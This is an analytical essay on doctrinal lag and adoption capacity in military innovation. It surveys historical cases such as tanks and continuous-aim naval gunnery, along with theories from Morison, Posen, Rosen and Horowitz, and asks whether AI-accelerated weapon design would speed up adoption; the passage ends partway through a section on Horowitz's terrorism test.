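# Organizational adoption capacity and doctrinal lag in military innovation

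## From a finished design to a force that can fight with it

Military innovation is a major change in how an armed force fights, and it does not always begin with a new weapon. The German army broke through the Allied trenches in 1918 with machine guns and mortars it already owned, after regrouping its infantry into small teams that could act on their own. Conversely, a force may receive a new weapon and then go for years without the organization, training or agreed methods to use it effectively. Doctrinal lag is the time between a weapon being technically usable and a force having a sound, taught way of using it.

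In 1964 the US Army commissioned a study of such delays from the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization, a group of military historians under Trevor Dupuy, a retired colonel. *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964) covers eighteen advances in killing power, from the long Macedonian pike to the atomic bomb. It puts the usual gap between the first experimental purchase of a weapon and its full use at about twenty years. The gap was that short only where a country had capable military leadership, coordinated its industry and science with its army, and had the chance to experiment in battle. It had not shrunk over the previous century, although inventions were arriving faster. Dupuy later wrote that working new weapons into doctrine had been "much more significant than invention of a weapon or adoption of a prototype" (reprinted in The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and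 Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare*, 2018).

There are reasons to be cautious about the twenty-year figure. The historians worked to a short deadline and did not claim their work was definitive. They also chose their eighteen advances for their importance in hindsight, which leaves out unsuccessful weapons.

### The stages, and the tank as an example

Between an idea and an effective force lie several pieces of work that different people do. Invention ends when someone shows that a device can work. Design turns the device into something a factory can build, and production makes it in quantity. Fielding is delivery to the units meant to use it. Adoption means taking up the weapon together with the changes in organization, training and doctrine that its effective use needs. (Dupuy's group used "adoption" more narrowly, for an army's decision to take a weapon into service, and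 called the later work "assimilation".)

The tank went through all of these stages slowly. According to the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization, the Austro-Hungarian army turned down a workable tank in 1911. The British became interested in a tracked armored vehicle in the autumn of 1914, and tanks were in battle by 1916, so design and first production took about two years under the pressure of war. British and French commanders then added tanks to their inventory without changing tactics, doctrine or organization, while the Germans rebuilt their infantry tactics but overlooked the tank. In 1918 the Allies copied the German team tactics and found that tanks fitted them well. Between the wars, German planners massed their armor, teamed it with infantry and gave it close air support. The organization's historians date the tank's full assimilation to the German campaigns of 1939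 and 1940.

That makes about 28 years from the rejected design and 23 from the first battle. Engineering took two of the 28. But the count starts with one army and ends with another, so neither total describes the delay in any single force. German units received tanks in quantity only in the 1930s, so Germany's own delay after delivery was far shorter than 23 years. Britain had tanks from the start, but another army worked out how to use them best.

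### What doctrine is and who writes it

Doctrine is a force's taught and shared account of how it fights, in manuals and in practice. Wright (2002), in *Doctrine is the True Center of Gravity for Force Transformation*, places it between small-unit drills and national strategy, and includes both written and unwritten rules as long as people generally accept them.

The arquebus was the first handgun good enough for armies to adopt on a large scale. Massed infantry fired it in a volley and then stood defenseless through a long reload. According to the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization, some fifty years passed before armies worked out the countermarch, in which the front rank fired and walked to the rear to reload while the ranks behind fired in turn. The countermarch required no improvement to the gun, but someone had to devise the drill and soldiers had to learn it.

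In the US Army, the Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, writes the broad doctrine manuals, and schools called Centers of Excellence write the detailed ones for their own fields, such as maneuver, fires or intelligence. *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI* (Nieberg, 2026) explains that the Leavenworth writers are not necessarily experts in their subjects. They work from exercise data, reports by units trying out new equipment and weekly briefings by specialists who follow the war in Ukraine, and they ask experts to check their drafts.

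A manual has no effect until officers and sergeants know it and units practice it. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC delivers new doctrine to equip unit leaders*, Colonel Richard Creed, the directorate's head, told unit leaders they must know what the doctrine prescribes for their kind of unit because their soldiers expect it. The Army also teaches doctrine through an interactive web tool. DVIDS's *TRADOC delivers new doctrine to equip junior leaders* quotes Army generals asking junior leaders to report what the manuals leave out.

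### How long a manual and a training cycle take

Firm figures on how long it takes to revise a manual are scarce and mostly old. Roosevelt reports in *New Army Doctrine Highlights Understanding Complexity* that FM 5-0, the Army's manual on planning and running operations, took three years to revise when General Martin Dempsey headed the Army's training and doctrine command. The Army Publishing Directorate, which turns approved text into official publications, allotted 18 months to its own process in guidance archived in 2013. That guidance covers Army publications in general and does not indicate how much of the 18 months a priority manual would need. Two or three years is a reasonable but rough estimate of revision time under the older system.

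The Army regards this as too slow. In August 2021, General Stanton of its Cyber Center of Excellence told reporters that field manuals took so long that his staff might issue a different class of publication to get guidance out sooner (FCW, *Army looks to revise cyber operations doctrine*, 2021). The Army has since gone further with drones. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Army Rewrites Drone Doctrine Force-Wide as “Drone Dominance” Becomes Priority* describes how it delivers the aircraft before the manuals are finished, collects the methods that soldiers invent, and continuously adds them to the manuals. The main operations manual, FM 3-0, received new material on constant observation by drones in March 2025, but the manual on how small units should employ their own drones was still in final drafting when the article appeared.

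Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan, one of the Leavenworth writers, told Nieberg that he works much faster with language models that compare dozens of reports and simplify his prose, though he has to check their output for made-up sources. The models probably speed up the writing, but they do less to speed up the step before it, in which units find out by trial what works.

Units also need time to train with new equipment. *Army Modernization* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the cycle the Army began to introduce in 2020. A regular unit spends about eight months receiving new equipment, about eight training and about eight available for missions, so it counts as ready to deploy about sixteen months after re-equipment starts. The Center for Army Lessons Learned adds that during this cycle leaders must also get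 rid of old equipment and often convert their units to a new type of organization. On this schedule, a unit that has just finished its equipping phase would wait another sixteen months for the next one, even if a new design appeared in the meantime. Actual phases vary in length, and commanders can ask for changes.

### The eight-part checklist

The Department of Defense uses a standard list of what has to be in place before new equipment is useful: doctrine, organization, training, materiel, leadership and education, personnel, facilities, and policy. Materiel is the equipment itself, and it is the only item on the list that a better design directly changes.

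It often makes them worse, at least for a time, because the entries depend on one another. New equipment may require a unit to train differently, find people with other specialties and build somewhere to store and repair it. A late decision about where to station the equipment delays the buildings, which in turn delays the training and the personnel moves. GAO reports that participants at a 2023 Army conference identified 91 decisions that leaders still had to make before they could complete the list for equipment on its way to units.

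By November 2023 the Army had delivered six new priority items under its modernization plan. GAO found that each had at least one unfinished entry, and most had three or more. The unfinished entries were usually facilities, training and policy. The Army defended the deliveries by saying that the need was urgent, often to protect soldiers, and that decision-makers checked whether the first unit could use the item safely and adequately. This is good evidence that equipment bought quickly can arrive before the rest of the list is finished, but weaker evidence about doctrine in particular, because the Defense Department withheld the counts for each entry from the public version and GAO did not measure how well the units then performed.

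### Measuring the delay

Absorption time runs from a weapon's first delivery until units are organized and trained to use it effectively. It starts later than doctrinal lag, which begins when the weapon is technically usable, and the two can differ greatly for the same weapon. To measure both and test them against combat, a historian needs four dates, each open to dispute: when the weapon was first usable, when it was first delivered, when its doctrine was settled, and when it was first used effectively in war.

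The first usable tank could be the Austro-Hungarian proposal of 1911 or the British machine of 1916, so the start of the lag can shift by five years. For delivery, the US Army records a "first unit equipped" date, but this only marks when one designated unit has both the item and the training planned for it. The Army does not intend every unit to receive the newest equipment, and it passes the equipment it replaces down to other units, so some units may still have old equipment years after the first unit gets the new.

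Doctrine is harder to date because a manual may lag behind practice or precede it. *Transformation and Innovation*, a study of the American services in the 1920s and 1930s, credits war games at the Naval War College with producing a carrier doctrine before the US Navy had an operational carrier. Taken literally, this means the lag was negative. But a publication date cannot establish whether the doctrine was already sound or became sound only after years of trials with real ships, since that requires judging its content.

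A force can show that it uses a weapon effectively in war only when there is a war, so it may have mastered the weapon decades before anyone can prove it. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization pointed out that a French officer commissioned in 1872 at the age of 21 would have been past sixty before he met a European enemy. The organization's test of assimilation had four criteria: confident use under a doctrine that coordinates the weapon with others, consistent success on the offensive, an ability to cope with countermeasures, and a sharp fall in the user's casualties. Its historians could fairly easily name a date when a weapon was not yet assimilated and another when it clearly was, but they found it hard to fix the point in between. Because the test depends partly on victory, an army that used its tanks well but lost to a larger one could fail it.

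The atomic bomb's adoption lag depends on what counts as "use". The bomb destroyed two cities in 1945, so it had almost no lag as a means of bombing cities. But by the Berlin blockade of 1948 the United States still had no policy, tactics or doctrine for using it in ground combat. That work had barely begun by 1953, the last year the study covers, so the lag for battlefield use was still open-ended.

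### The question AI raises

If AI allowed engineers to finish a weapon design in months instead of years, armed forces would save only the time cut from design, assuming the stages follow one another and the later ones take as long as before. The share of the total time this saves depends on the weapon and on how much the stages overlap. The Pentagon's rapid-fielding route for proven technology gives some idea of the proportions. It aims to begin production within six months of a program's start and allows up to five years to complete fielding. Those figures are targets and ceilings, and they include factory time, but the longer part comes after the design is done.

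Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, argues that full use of autonomous drones would need new doctrine, force structures, training and supply arrangements, and that a major war might not leave time for them. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, builds partly on the political scientist Michael Horowitz's theory that the speed of adoption depends on organizational change as well as money. He cites the Army's fitness test, which took twelve years to replace, but this is not strong evidence because Congress intervened and no enemy threat made the change urgent. He also notes that the Pentagon has abolished its slow formal process for stating what equipment it requires, a reform that may speed purchases without shortening the months a unit spends in training.

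The later stages could also speed up. Forces could write and rehearse doctrine while engineers are still at work, as the US Navy did with carriers, or let units learn on early models, as the US Army is now doing with drones. Frequent new designs could instead slow these stages down if each model arrived before soldiers had mastered the last.

Four kinds of evidence can help show which of these is likely. Statistical comparisons across many countries can test whether richer or more adaptable forces take up innovations sooner, but they have to reduce "adoption" to a date or a yes or no. Historical case studies trace the decisions themselves, and the best of them compare forces with nearly the same equipment. Wright's three interwar navies, for example, had access to much the same aircraft and ships but got different results from them. However, historians know who won, which can bias their explanations.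 Surveys and experiments with soldiers can isolate what makes a person willing to trust a machine, but soldiers may act differently in a unit than their questionnaire answers suggest. Audits and reporting on drones and AI now in service provide the most direct evidence, but most of these systems are still being adopted, so the sources can't yet show how long the delay will be, only its minimum length.

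## Theories of why armed forces change slowly

Historians and political scientists explain doctrinal lag in several ways. They disagree about who holds change back and who can force it through, and therefore about where the bottleneck is. Faster design would relieve only some of the bottlenecks they identify.

### Naval gunnery around 1900

The American historian Elting Morison (1950) studied the US Navy's adoption of continuous-aim firing, a case in which the guns themselves were not the problem. The method keeps a naval gun on its target while the ship rolls. A British captain, Percy Scott, devised it in 1898, and the US Navy took it up between 1900 and 1902.

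Under the old method, a gun pointer (the sailor who aimed and fired) estimated the range, set the barrel to the matching elevation and waited for the ship's roll to bring his sights onto the target. He could fire only as often as the ship rolled, and he had to press the button slightly early to allow for his reaction time. Some guns had telescopic sights lashed to the barrel, but few pointers kept an eye to the telescope when they fired because the recoil drove the eyepiece into it.

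During target practice in rough weather, Scott noticed that one pointer was shooting better than the others. The man was working his elevating wheel back and forth to counter the ship's roll, apparently without realizing it. Scott changed the gear ratio so that every pointer could do this easily, and mounted the telescope on a sleeve that let the barrel recoil without moving the telescope. He also rigged a small moving target at the muzzle for daily practice. By then, the rifled gun and its elevating gear had been at sea for about forty years.

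Morison claims that British and American accuracy rose by about 3,000 percent in six years, but he shows no calculation and asks readers to take his word. In 1899 five American ships each fired for five minutes at an old lightship 1,600 yards away and made two hits between them, both on the sails. Six years later one gunner made fifteen hits in a minute at the same range, on a target 75 feet by 25. Comparing a squadron's shooting with one man's score on a different target can't support an exact percentage, but the improvement was clearly very large.

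William Sims, an American lieutenant, learned the method from Scott in China in 1900 and sent Washington thirteen reports on it over two years. At first nobody replied. When he circulated copies among other officers, the chief of the Bureau of Ordnance, which supplied the guns, answered that American equipment was as good as British, that training was the ships' responsibility, and that continuous aim was impossible. The bureau had run a test on land and found that five men could not move a six-inch gun fast enough to follow a five-degree roll in ten seconds. But a gun on land lacks the momentum that helps a pointer at sea. Officials then called Sims an egotist and a liar. He wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, who brought him home late in 1902 and made him Inspector of Target Practice.

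The bureau resisted partly because Sims was junior and far away, and was criticizing equipment that its own men had designed. The Navy had also just beaten Spain with the old method, although only 121 of its 9,500 shots had hit. Morison gives more weight to the idea that a navy is a society arranged around its weapons. The men in Washington were right to expect an upheaval, because better gunnery changed shipboard routine, ship design and fleet tactics, and gave the once minor gunnery officer power and better prospects of promotion. Morison also thinks Sims made things worse by attacking them so fiercely that they couldn't give way without looking weak or wrong.

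The dates suggest that open obstruction accounted for a small part of the delay. In 1892 an American officer, Bradley Fiske, installed a telescopic sight aboard ship and sketched a vague version of continuous aim, but his commanding officer condemned the sight and Fiske moved on to another invention. Official backing came in 1902, after Sims had campaigned for about two years, so for most of the decade nobody in the US Navy was pushing the idea.

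Morison's conclusion that the Navy could not reform itself without outside force is probably too strong. Blackley (2023), in *Laying the Groundwork for Sims*, calls Albert Niblack, the first Inspector of Target Practice, a driving force behind the Navy's modernization. A journal of the period, preserved by Maritime History of the Great Lakes, dates Niblack's appointment to 1901, so the Navy already had an officer working on gunnery before Sims came home. A reviewer for the online magazine War on the Rocks similarly criticizes Morison's biography of Sims for missing some of the technical and organizational changes around him.

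If Morison is right that the navy is a society, resistance to a new weapon depends on how much it disrupts ranks and routines. A better shell for an existing gun would enter service quickly, while a weapon that made a group of officers less important would meet opposition no matter how quickly it was designed. Faster design would then cause more of these disputes per decade.

Morison's essay also gives an example of a technique that kept changing. Ten American companies began making steel by the Bessemer process between 1864 and 1871. Nine imported British workmen who knew the process, and the tenth, Cambria, employed Pennsylvania farm boys. As the process improved, the British workers resisted each change and the farm boys adapted, and by the end of the 1870s Cambria was well ahead. By analogy, a new unit without old habits might gain more from rapid design than an experienced one. But Morison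 doesn't consider other reasons for Cambria's success, so the example is only suggestive.

### Civilian pressure and dissenting officers

Political scientists later built a general theory around the outsider and the rebellious insider. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Posen compares Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. He tests organization theory, which explains behavior by the needs of large organizations, against balance-of-power theory, which explains it by the threats states face. He finds balance-of-power theory more useful, but his account of innovation draws on both theories.

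One theory holds that resistance to change is often a sensible response to danger. It starts with the military's dislike of uncertainty. According to a summary by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Posen's list of the sources of that uncertainty includes domestic politics, intervention by the civilians who control the money, and the lack of realistic practice. A settled doctrine reduces the uncertainty because everyone knows what everyone else will do. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Military Organizations, the Business of War, and what it means for Innovation* argue that an army about to go to war may reasonably prefer a poor doctrine that everyone accepts to no agreed doctrine at all. The notes add that officers depend heavily on their service because, unlike doctors or lawyers, they have only one possible employer.

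Civilians mostly leave the services alone until a foreign threat alarms them. They then look more closely at whether the military's plans fit the danger, but they lack the expertise to write better ones. For that they need what Posen calls mavericks, officers with unconventional ideas who are willing to work with them. Civilians use their authority to protect these officers and get their ideas past the hierarchy. Posen's main example of success is Britain's air defense system of the late 1930s.

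Two other political scientists revised parts of this argument. Deborah Avant asked whether civilians are united enough to steer an army. In Britain, the cabinet normally controls both policy and the parliamentary majority. In the United States, the president and Congress share control, so an army that dislikes what one wants can appeal to the other. Avant used this difference to explain why the British army adapted to colonial wars more readily than the US Army adapted to Vietnam. Kimberly Zisk studied Soviet planning and found that officers responded to changes in NATO's doctrine on their own initiative, although political leaders and, later, civilian experts helped shape the response. If she is right, a threat can lead officers to change doctrine without civilians forcing them.

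Posen's theory implies that faster design would make little difference outside a crisis, because the services would keep their existing doctrine while finished designs accumulated. In a crisis, civilians and mavericks would have more designs to choose from, so more could change at once. A constant stream of new designs might also make officers hold more tightly to their doctrine, since each one makes the next war harder to imagine. The result would be different if a rival's designs also arrived faster, because those designs would cause alarm sooner.

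Some evidence goes against the idea that armies keep their doctrine until outsiders intervene. War on the Rocks counts seven revisions of the US Army's main operations manual after Vietnam, several of them major changes of approach, though the count doesn't cover what units did in practice.

### Promotion and the rise of young specialists

Stephen Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991) argues that the solution to slow change comes from within the service. Rosen studied major innovations, which change how a combat arm fights or how it relates to other arms. Haelig's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* (2017) describes Rosen's peacetime process as slow and led by senior officers, with little direct civilian input.

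In Rosen's account, innovation begins when respected senior officers decide that the conditions of war have changed. They develop a new "theory of victory", an account of how their service will win the next war, and work out which new tasks it requires. They then create a career path on which young officers can specialize in those tasks and still get promoted. Eventually these specialists reach senior rank and control money, training and promotions. The US Navy's treatment of its aviators between the world wars is a standard example.

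Promotion is central because a new specialty is a risky choice for an ambitious officer. If the officers who decide promotions all made their names in the old specialty, they may not value success in the new one. Bureaucratic politics, the competition among services, branches and offices over budgets, missions and careers, therefore affects the career choices of individual lieutenants. Even when senior officers praise a new weapon, few capable junior officers will devote their careers to it if they expect to retire as majors.

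An American officer usually needs about twenty years to become a colonel, or a captain in the navy, so on Rosen's theory peacetime change takes roughly a generation. Suppose, for illustration, that engineers cut the time to design a weapon from six years to one. If the career path opens only when the design is finished, the total falls from 26 years to 21. If senior officers open it when design begins, the total is twenty years either way, and faster design saves no time. On Rosen's theory, then, faster design does little to speed up change when a weapon needs a new kind of officer.

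Officers specialize in a task, such as flying from ships, rather than in a model of aircraft, and the models they use may change many times during one career. Once specialists in the task hold senior posts, they can adopt new models without another twenty-year wait. Faster design would therefore help established specialties much more than new ones.

It is less clear whether war shortens the process. Haelig says it does, because forces can test ideas in combat and casualties open senior posts to new people. Rosen is more pessimistic, according to an online summary of *Winning the Next War*, and argues that wartime innovation usually comes later and is less decisive than peacetime innovation. Both may have a point, partly because a force learns the right lesson from combat only if it measures the right thing. Haelig warns that planners can't judge a new method if they don't understand the strategic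 goal it serves.

The American wars after 2001 don't fit neatly into either category. Officer losses were too low to open up senior posts, and the military was preparing for a different kind of war from the one it was fighting. Haelig points out that the Air Force nevertheless created two career fields for drone operations and offered pilots incentives to switch from crewed aircraft. These steps are Rosen's peacetime mechanism, used during a war. They support his description of how services change, but they don't establish that the change made the services more effective.

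### Rivalry between services and loyalty to branches

Other scholars think competition between services drives innovation. Harvey Sapolsky, in his 1972 history of Polaris, the US Navy's first submarine-launched ballistic missile, and Owen Cote, in his doctoral thesis of the 1990s, both point to rivalry with the Air Force as a cause. In the 1950s the Air Force dominated planning for nuclear war and received a large share of the defense budget. The Navy could win part of the mission by offering a missile that the Soviet Union would find harder to destroy than weapons based on land. This gave the Navy a reason to innovate, even though many naval officers preferred to spend the money on ordinary ships.

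Haelig explains why rivals outside a service may achieve more than reformers inside it. Branches of the same service share a chief and a budget, so a powerful branch can often suppress a weaker one. Separate services have more equal influence and can't easily stop each other.

Rivalry between services can also produce bad innovations. Andrew Bacevich's study of the US Army in the 1950s describes how the Army reorganized its divisions for a nuclear battlefield while it was losing money and prestige to the Air Force. Competition gave the Army a reason to look modern but not to find out what would work. It abandoned the new divisions within a few years.

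Some services stop competing with each other. While rewriting US Army doctrine in the 1970s, General William DePuy decided that changing his own service was hard enough. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, he more or less made a private agreement to leave everything beyond a certain line on the battlefield to the Air Force. Such agreements bring predictability but discourage ideas that cross the line. The lecture notes cite close air support and long-range patrol aircraft in the Battle of the Atlantic as innovations that struggled because they fell between services.

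If weapon designs arrived faster, services competing openly for budgets would have more to offer and would probably buy sooner. They would still have to agree before adopting weapons that required two services to change together. A service could also buy a weapon before working out how to use it, since a promising weapon can be enough to win a budget contest.

Branches compete in a similar way, and loyalty matters as well as money. Edward Katzenbach's 1958 essay on horse cavalry in the twentieth century is the classic study. Armies kept mounted regiments long after machine guns and modern rifles had made a charge close to suicidal. Katzenbach described how cavalry officers dismissed the evidence of each war as the product of special circumstances, and how they faced no decisive test during years of peace. They also had a way of life to protect, since riding was part of their training, their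 social standing and their idea of a good officer.

Soldiers' loyalty to their branch and its weapon may be partly vanity, but it also helps hold a unit together. According to the MIT notes, armies need attachments in peacetime to things like the horse, the tank, the infantryman's rifle and the piloted fighter, because war is a distant prospect and pay alone doesn't make people willing to die for one another. A reformer who attacks the weapon therefore also threatens the pride that the unit will need in battle.

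Officers loyal to their branch would therefore judge new designs by whether they help it. Cavalrymen could welcome a better saddle or a lighter carbine, since neither threatened the horse's role. If designs that replaced a branch's central weapon arrived faster, its officers would have more of them to oppose but no new reason to accept them.

### Culture

Other scholars focus on the beliefs officers already share before they argue about money or careers. Elizabeth Kier argued in the 1990s that a military's culture limits the doctrines its officers can seriously imagine. Her main case is the French army's conclusion that short-service conscripts were fit only for a defensive war. Officers elsewhere could have reached a different conclusion about the same conscripts.

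Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff identified three ways such beliefs change. Senior leaders may deliberately reshape them, an external shock may discredit them, or a force may imitate foreign militaries it regards as more professional. Design speed has no direct effect on the first two. It might encourage imitation if other forces visibly did well with new weapons, although a force can copy the equipment and miss the ideas behind it.

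Dima Adamsky's comparison of the United States, the Soviet Union and Israel is the most useful for thinking about faster design, because it shows that being good at designing weapons did not make a country quick to understand them. According to Stuart Griffin's summary in *Military Innovation Studies* (2017), the United States led in information technology and built the new weapons based on it. The Soviet Union was least able to build them, but its theorists were the first to see that these weapons would change the character of war. Israel was the first to apply them directly, but only for narrow battlefield purposes.

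A force with abundant new designs might therefore treat most of them as better versions of what it already has. A force with the right ideas but weak engineers would gain more from new designs, provided it could also manufacture the weapons. Faster design would have eased the Soviet shortage of designs far more than the American shortage of ideas. This is an inference from Adamsky's three countries, which are too few to show how often ideas and designs are mismatched.

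### Change from below

In a 2006 survey of research on military innovation, Adam Grissom grouped the explanations into four schools: relations between civilians and the military, competition between services, competition within a service, and culture. He criticized all four for focusing mainly on change from the top and largely overlooking soldiers and junior officers who find a new method and spread it themselves. German crews in the Spanish Civil War, for example, used an 88 mm anti-aircraft gun against tanks. A German army review of 1937 dismissed the gun for that role, but it later became one of the best-known anti-tank weapons of the Second World War.

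Researchers responded with many studies of Iraq and Afghanistan, where Western armies gave them unusual access. Griffin reviewed this work a decade after Grissom and described a dispute over how much the armies had learned. Farrell found that British units in Helmand, a province of Afghanistan, had adapted, but Anthony King questioned how far their approach had changed. Sergio Catignani argued that informal networks of soldiers could solve a problem well without the army as an institution learning anything. Success in the field could even remove the pressure on headquarters to change training and doctrine.

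Nina Kollars found something similar when she studied the gun trucks that American soldiers improvised in Vietnam and Iraq. The soldiers formed networks that dealt effectively with the immediate danger but did not necessarily lead to lasting innovation. Raphael Marcus studied Israel's attempts to close this gap with formal systems for collecting and passing on battlefield lessons.

Soldiers in contact with an enemy would probably benefit soonest from faster design. They can try a new device within days, and they have an urgent reason to find out whether it works. But if nobody collects what they learn, the next unit may have to begin again, and faster design would improve particular units without shortening the doctrinal lag of the whole force. Most of the evidence on learning from below comes from wars. Griffin notes that there are few good studies of it in peacetime, either because it rarely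 happens or because researchers haven't looked.

### How well the theories hold up

The gunnery case shows how hard it is to choose among these theories. The roles of a president and a maverick lieutenant fit Posen's theory, and the better promotions that gunnery officers later received fit Rosen's. Cultural scholars can interpret the case as a naval society defending its way of life. An account of change from below could begin with the unnamed British sailor who turned his wheel to offset the ship's roll.

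None of these theories fits the case perfectly. Posen expects alarm about a foreign threat to bring a civilian and a maverick together. Both are present here, but Morison describes no foreign threat that frightened Roosevelt into acting, and says the president simply liked to answer such appeals when he conveniently could. The change also took much less than the generation Rosen expects, perhaps because continuous aim needed only retrained pointers and altered equipment, whereas Rosen was writing about larger changes that created new kinds of officer.

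Scholars also return to the same few episodes, especially the British, French and German forces between the wars, and they disagree about what happened. Posen credits civilian intervention for British air defense, while Rosen gives more credit to officers who had begun the work earlier. Posen and Kier explain French doctrine differently, and Griffin points out that the historian Robert Doughty disagrees with both in important respects. John Nagl attributed British success against insurgents in Malaya and American failure in Vietnam to differences in how the two armies learned, but later historians challenged his premise that the British were culturally suited to such wars. Agreement among several theories about one case is therefore weak evidence for them, particularly if they rely on the same mistaken account of it.

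Griffin complains mainly that the schools rarely confront each other. Cultural scholars tend to present culture as an addition to Posen's theory, though they could have undercut it by arguing that beliefs determine what counts as a threat. Kier states that culture has causal force of its own but later qualifies the claim, and Adamsky stresses that his findings are compatible with explanations based on external threats. Griffin thinks the field's close ties to the military encourage this, because many of its researchers are serving or former officers, or teach them, and are more interested in practical advice than in theoretical debate.

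Haelig recommends using different theories for different parts of the problem. He cites Bradd Hayes, a naval officer who found no single dominant theory in his case studies in the 1990s. Combining theories is reasonable for explaining the past, since a president, a promotion board and a rival service may all have mattered. It is much less helpful for prediction, because anyone free to choose the theory after seeing the result can explain any result.

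The theories differ on when change should happen, so timing offers a fairer test. If Posen is right, changes should cluster after threats become alarming. If Rosen is right, a new specialty should gain influence gradually as its first officers are promoted. If rivalry drives change, it should come when budgets and missions are in dispute. If culture prevents change, a doctrine should stay in place even after the threat and the budget have changed. A historian could check these patterns across many weapons, including ones that forces rejected. Most of the studies Griffin reviews don't do this, because they start with a famous success or failure and try to explain it.

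That habit comes partly from an assumption that innovation is good. Scholars often count a change as an innovation only if it made a force more effective, and they tend to treat a refusal to change as a failure. Griffin says they seldom study cases in which refusing was right. One senior American officer in Saigon reportedly said he would not let the Army's institutions and doctrine be destroyed just to win in Vietnam. Griffin questions whether the officer, who is usually quoted as an example of blind stubbornness, was so foolish, given that the Army was also preparing for a conventional war in Europe against a far more dangerous enemy.

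The same doubt applies to the harm done by doctrinal lag. Gunnery officials who resisted Sims were wrong, and so were the cavalrymen, but the Army officers who doubted the nuclear-battlefield divisions of the 1950s were largely right. Unless testing also improved, faster design would produce more poor weapons as well as more good ones, and a force would spend months retraining for each poor one it adopted. A study limited to weapons that later proved important, like the one by Dupuy's group, will make slow adoption look more harmful than it was.

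## Adoption-capacity theory and its statistical tests

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) starts from the innovation and asks what a force needs to adopt it. A state or group needs money to buy or build the technology and an organization that can change its recruiting, training and operations. Horowitz calls the ability to meet both needs adoption capacity. His theory is easier to test than those of Posen or Rosen because a researcher can, in principle, score the adoption capacity of many forces before an innovation appears and then check which ones adopted it.

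According to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, adoption-capacity theory covers only major changes in warfare that matter to the leading militaries. Each has a "demonstration point", when the first user shows the rest of the world roughly what the innovation can do. For the atomic bomb this was Hiroshima. Other states can then try to adopt or counter the innovation. They can also side with or against the country that has it, or stay neutral. Horowitz expects a few risk-taking states to adopt first, then the majority, then the stragglers.

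The theory concerns a state's ability to adopt an innovation rather than its desire to. Horowitz accepts that threats, geography and domestic politics affect whether a state wants an innovation, but he doesn't try to explain those differences. His critics focus on this gap.

### Measuring money and organizational capital

Financial intensity depends mainly on the cost per unit. Horowitz rates it lower when the technology also has civilian uses, because the armed forces then don't have to pay the whole cost.

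Organizational capital is harder to observe because it consists of doctrine, education and training rather than equipment. Business researchers estimate a company's organizational capital by subtracting the value of its physical assets from its stock-market value, but armies have no stock-market value. Inferring organizational capital from whether an army adopted an innovation would be circular, because adoption is what organizational capital is meant to explain. In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), Horowitz therefore proposes three measurements from just before the innovation appears.

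Critical task focus is how narrowly a force defines its main job. A force that defines the job by its goal can change methods more easily than one that treats a particular method as the job. Horowitz gives the US Army in Vietnam as an example of a harmful focus. In his account, it was so committed to overwhelming firepower that it measured success by counting bodies and had trouble adopting counterinsurgency methods. For states, he judges the focus from internal documents.

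Spending on experimentation is the money a force puts into trying disruptive ideas, which would require it to work differently. Horowitz measures it from budgets.

Organizational age is the time since a country last changed its regime or lost a major war. The idea comes from the economist Mancur Olson. As an organization ages, it acquires more levels of decision-making and more people who can block a change, many of whom owe their standing to existing methods. A defeat or revolution removes some of them. The German army of the early 1930s was much younger than the British army by this measure, because Germany had lost a war and changed its regime in 1918.

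Horowitz also estimates how much organizational capital each innovation requires by looking at its first user. If that organization was young, experimental and broadly focused, he concludes that the innovation requires a lot. This is a weak point because it relies on one organization per innovation, and that organization may have been more flexible than the innovation required.

An article in the Yale Review of International Studies objects that Horowitz never properly defines organizational capital and that his three measures leave out obvious factors such as the education of a force's personnel. Age could also indicate more capacity to adapt rather than less, since an old organization may have survived because it adapted well. These objections don't refute the theory, but they make it important to check which measure each test uses.

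### The predictions and the four cases

The more money or organizational change an innovation requires, the more slowly it should spread and the fewer states should attempt it. An attempt should succeed only if the state has enough money and can make the necessary organizational changes.

| Money needed | Organizational change needed | Expected spread | Horowitz's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Slowest, with very few adopters | Aircraft carriers |
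| High | Low | Slow, limited mainly to those who can pay | Nuclear weapons |
| Medium | Medium | In between | All-big-gun battle fleet |
| Low | High | Limited to organizations that can change | Suicide terrorism |
| Low | Low | Fastest and widest | None of the four |

Expensive innovations tend to favor rich states, but innovations that require a major reorganization can put the same states at a disadvantage because their large bureaucracies are inflexible. Innovations of the second kind also give the first user a longer lead.

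Aircraft carriers are expensive and require a navy to combine ships, aircraft and crews in a new way. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, according to Albert Chavez's review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Horowitz finds that after the Second World War the technology spread further than the ability to fight with it. Most naval powers stopped competing, relied on the United States, or bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten its carriers. This fits the theory's prediction partly because Horowitz sets a high standard for success. A reviewer in the Yale Review of International Studies complains that he seems to require a very large carrier with a full set of escorts, so France's smaller *Charles de Gaulle* counts as a failure. A graded scale would show more partial successes.

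The obstacle to adopting nuclear weapons is money. According to a summary of the argument in Strategic Studies Quarterly, even a crude bomb gives a state enormous power, and the state can spread the expense over many years. The cost has also fallen as information has spread and more scientists have gained experience, which has allowed more states to adopt the weapons. But many states that could afford a bomb chose to rely on an American alliance instead. Two cases suggest that motive can matter as much as money. South Korea dropped its program after the United States extended its nuclear protection, while North Korea built weapons despite having one of the world's poorest economies.

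The low rating for organizational change fits the bombing of cities but not ground combat, where American doctrine lagged for years. The same weapon can therefore belong in different rows of the table, depending on how a force intends to use it.

For the battle fleet, Horowitz rates both demands as medium. HMS *Dreadnought*, a British battleship of 1906 whose main armament was all big guns, made older battleships obsolete, and Britain had the most of these to replace. Germany began at a disadvantage but gained ground because it had no large outdated fleet to rebuild or abandon. Its experience resembles what happened at the Cambria steelworks, where men without old habits overtook experienced ones. This suggests that a fast succession of designs would hurt the leading force most.

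### A test on 233 terrorist groups

Horowitz's statistical test uses suicide terrorism, which has two advantages for testing the role of organizational capital. The equipment costs very little, so differences in money should hardly matter. There are also hundreds of terrorist groups, most of which never adopted the tactic.
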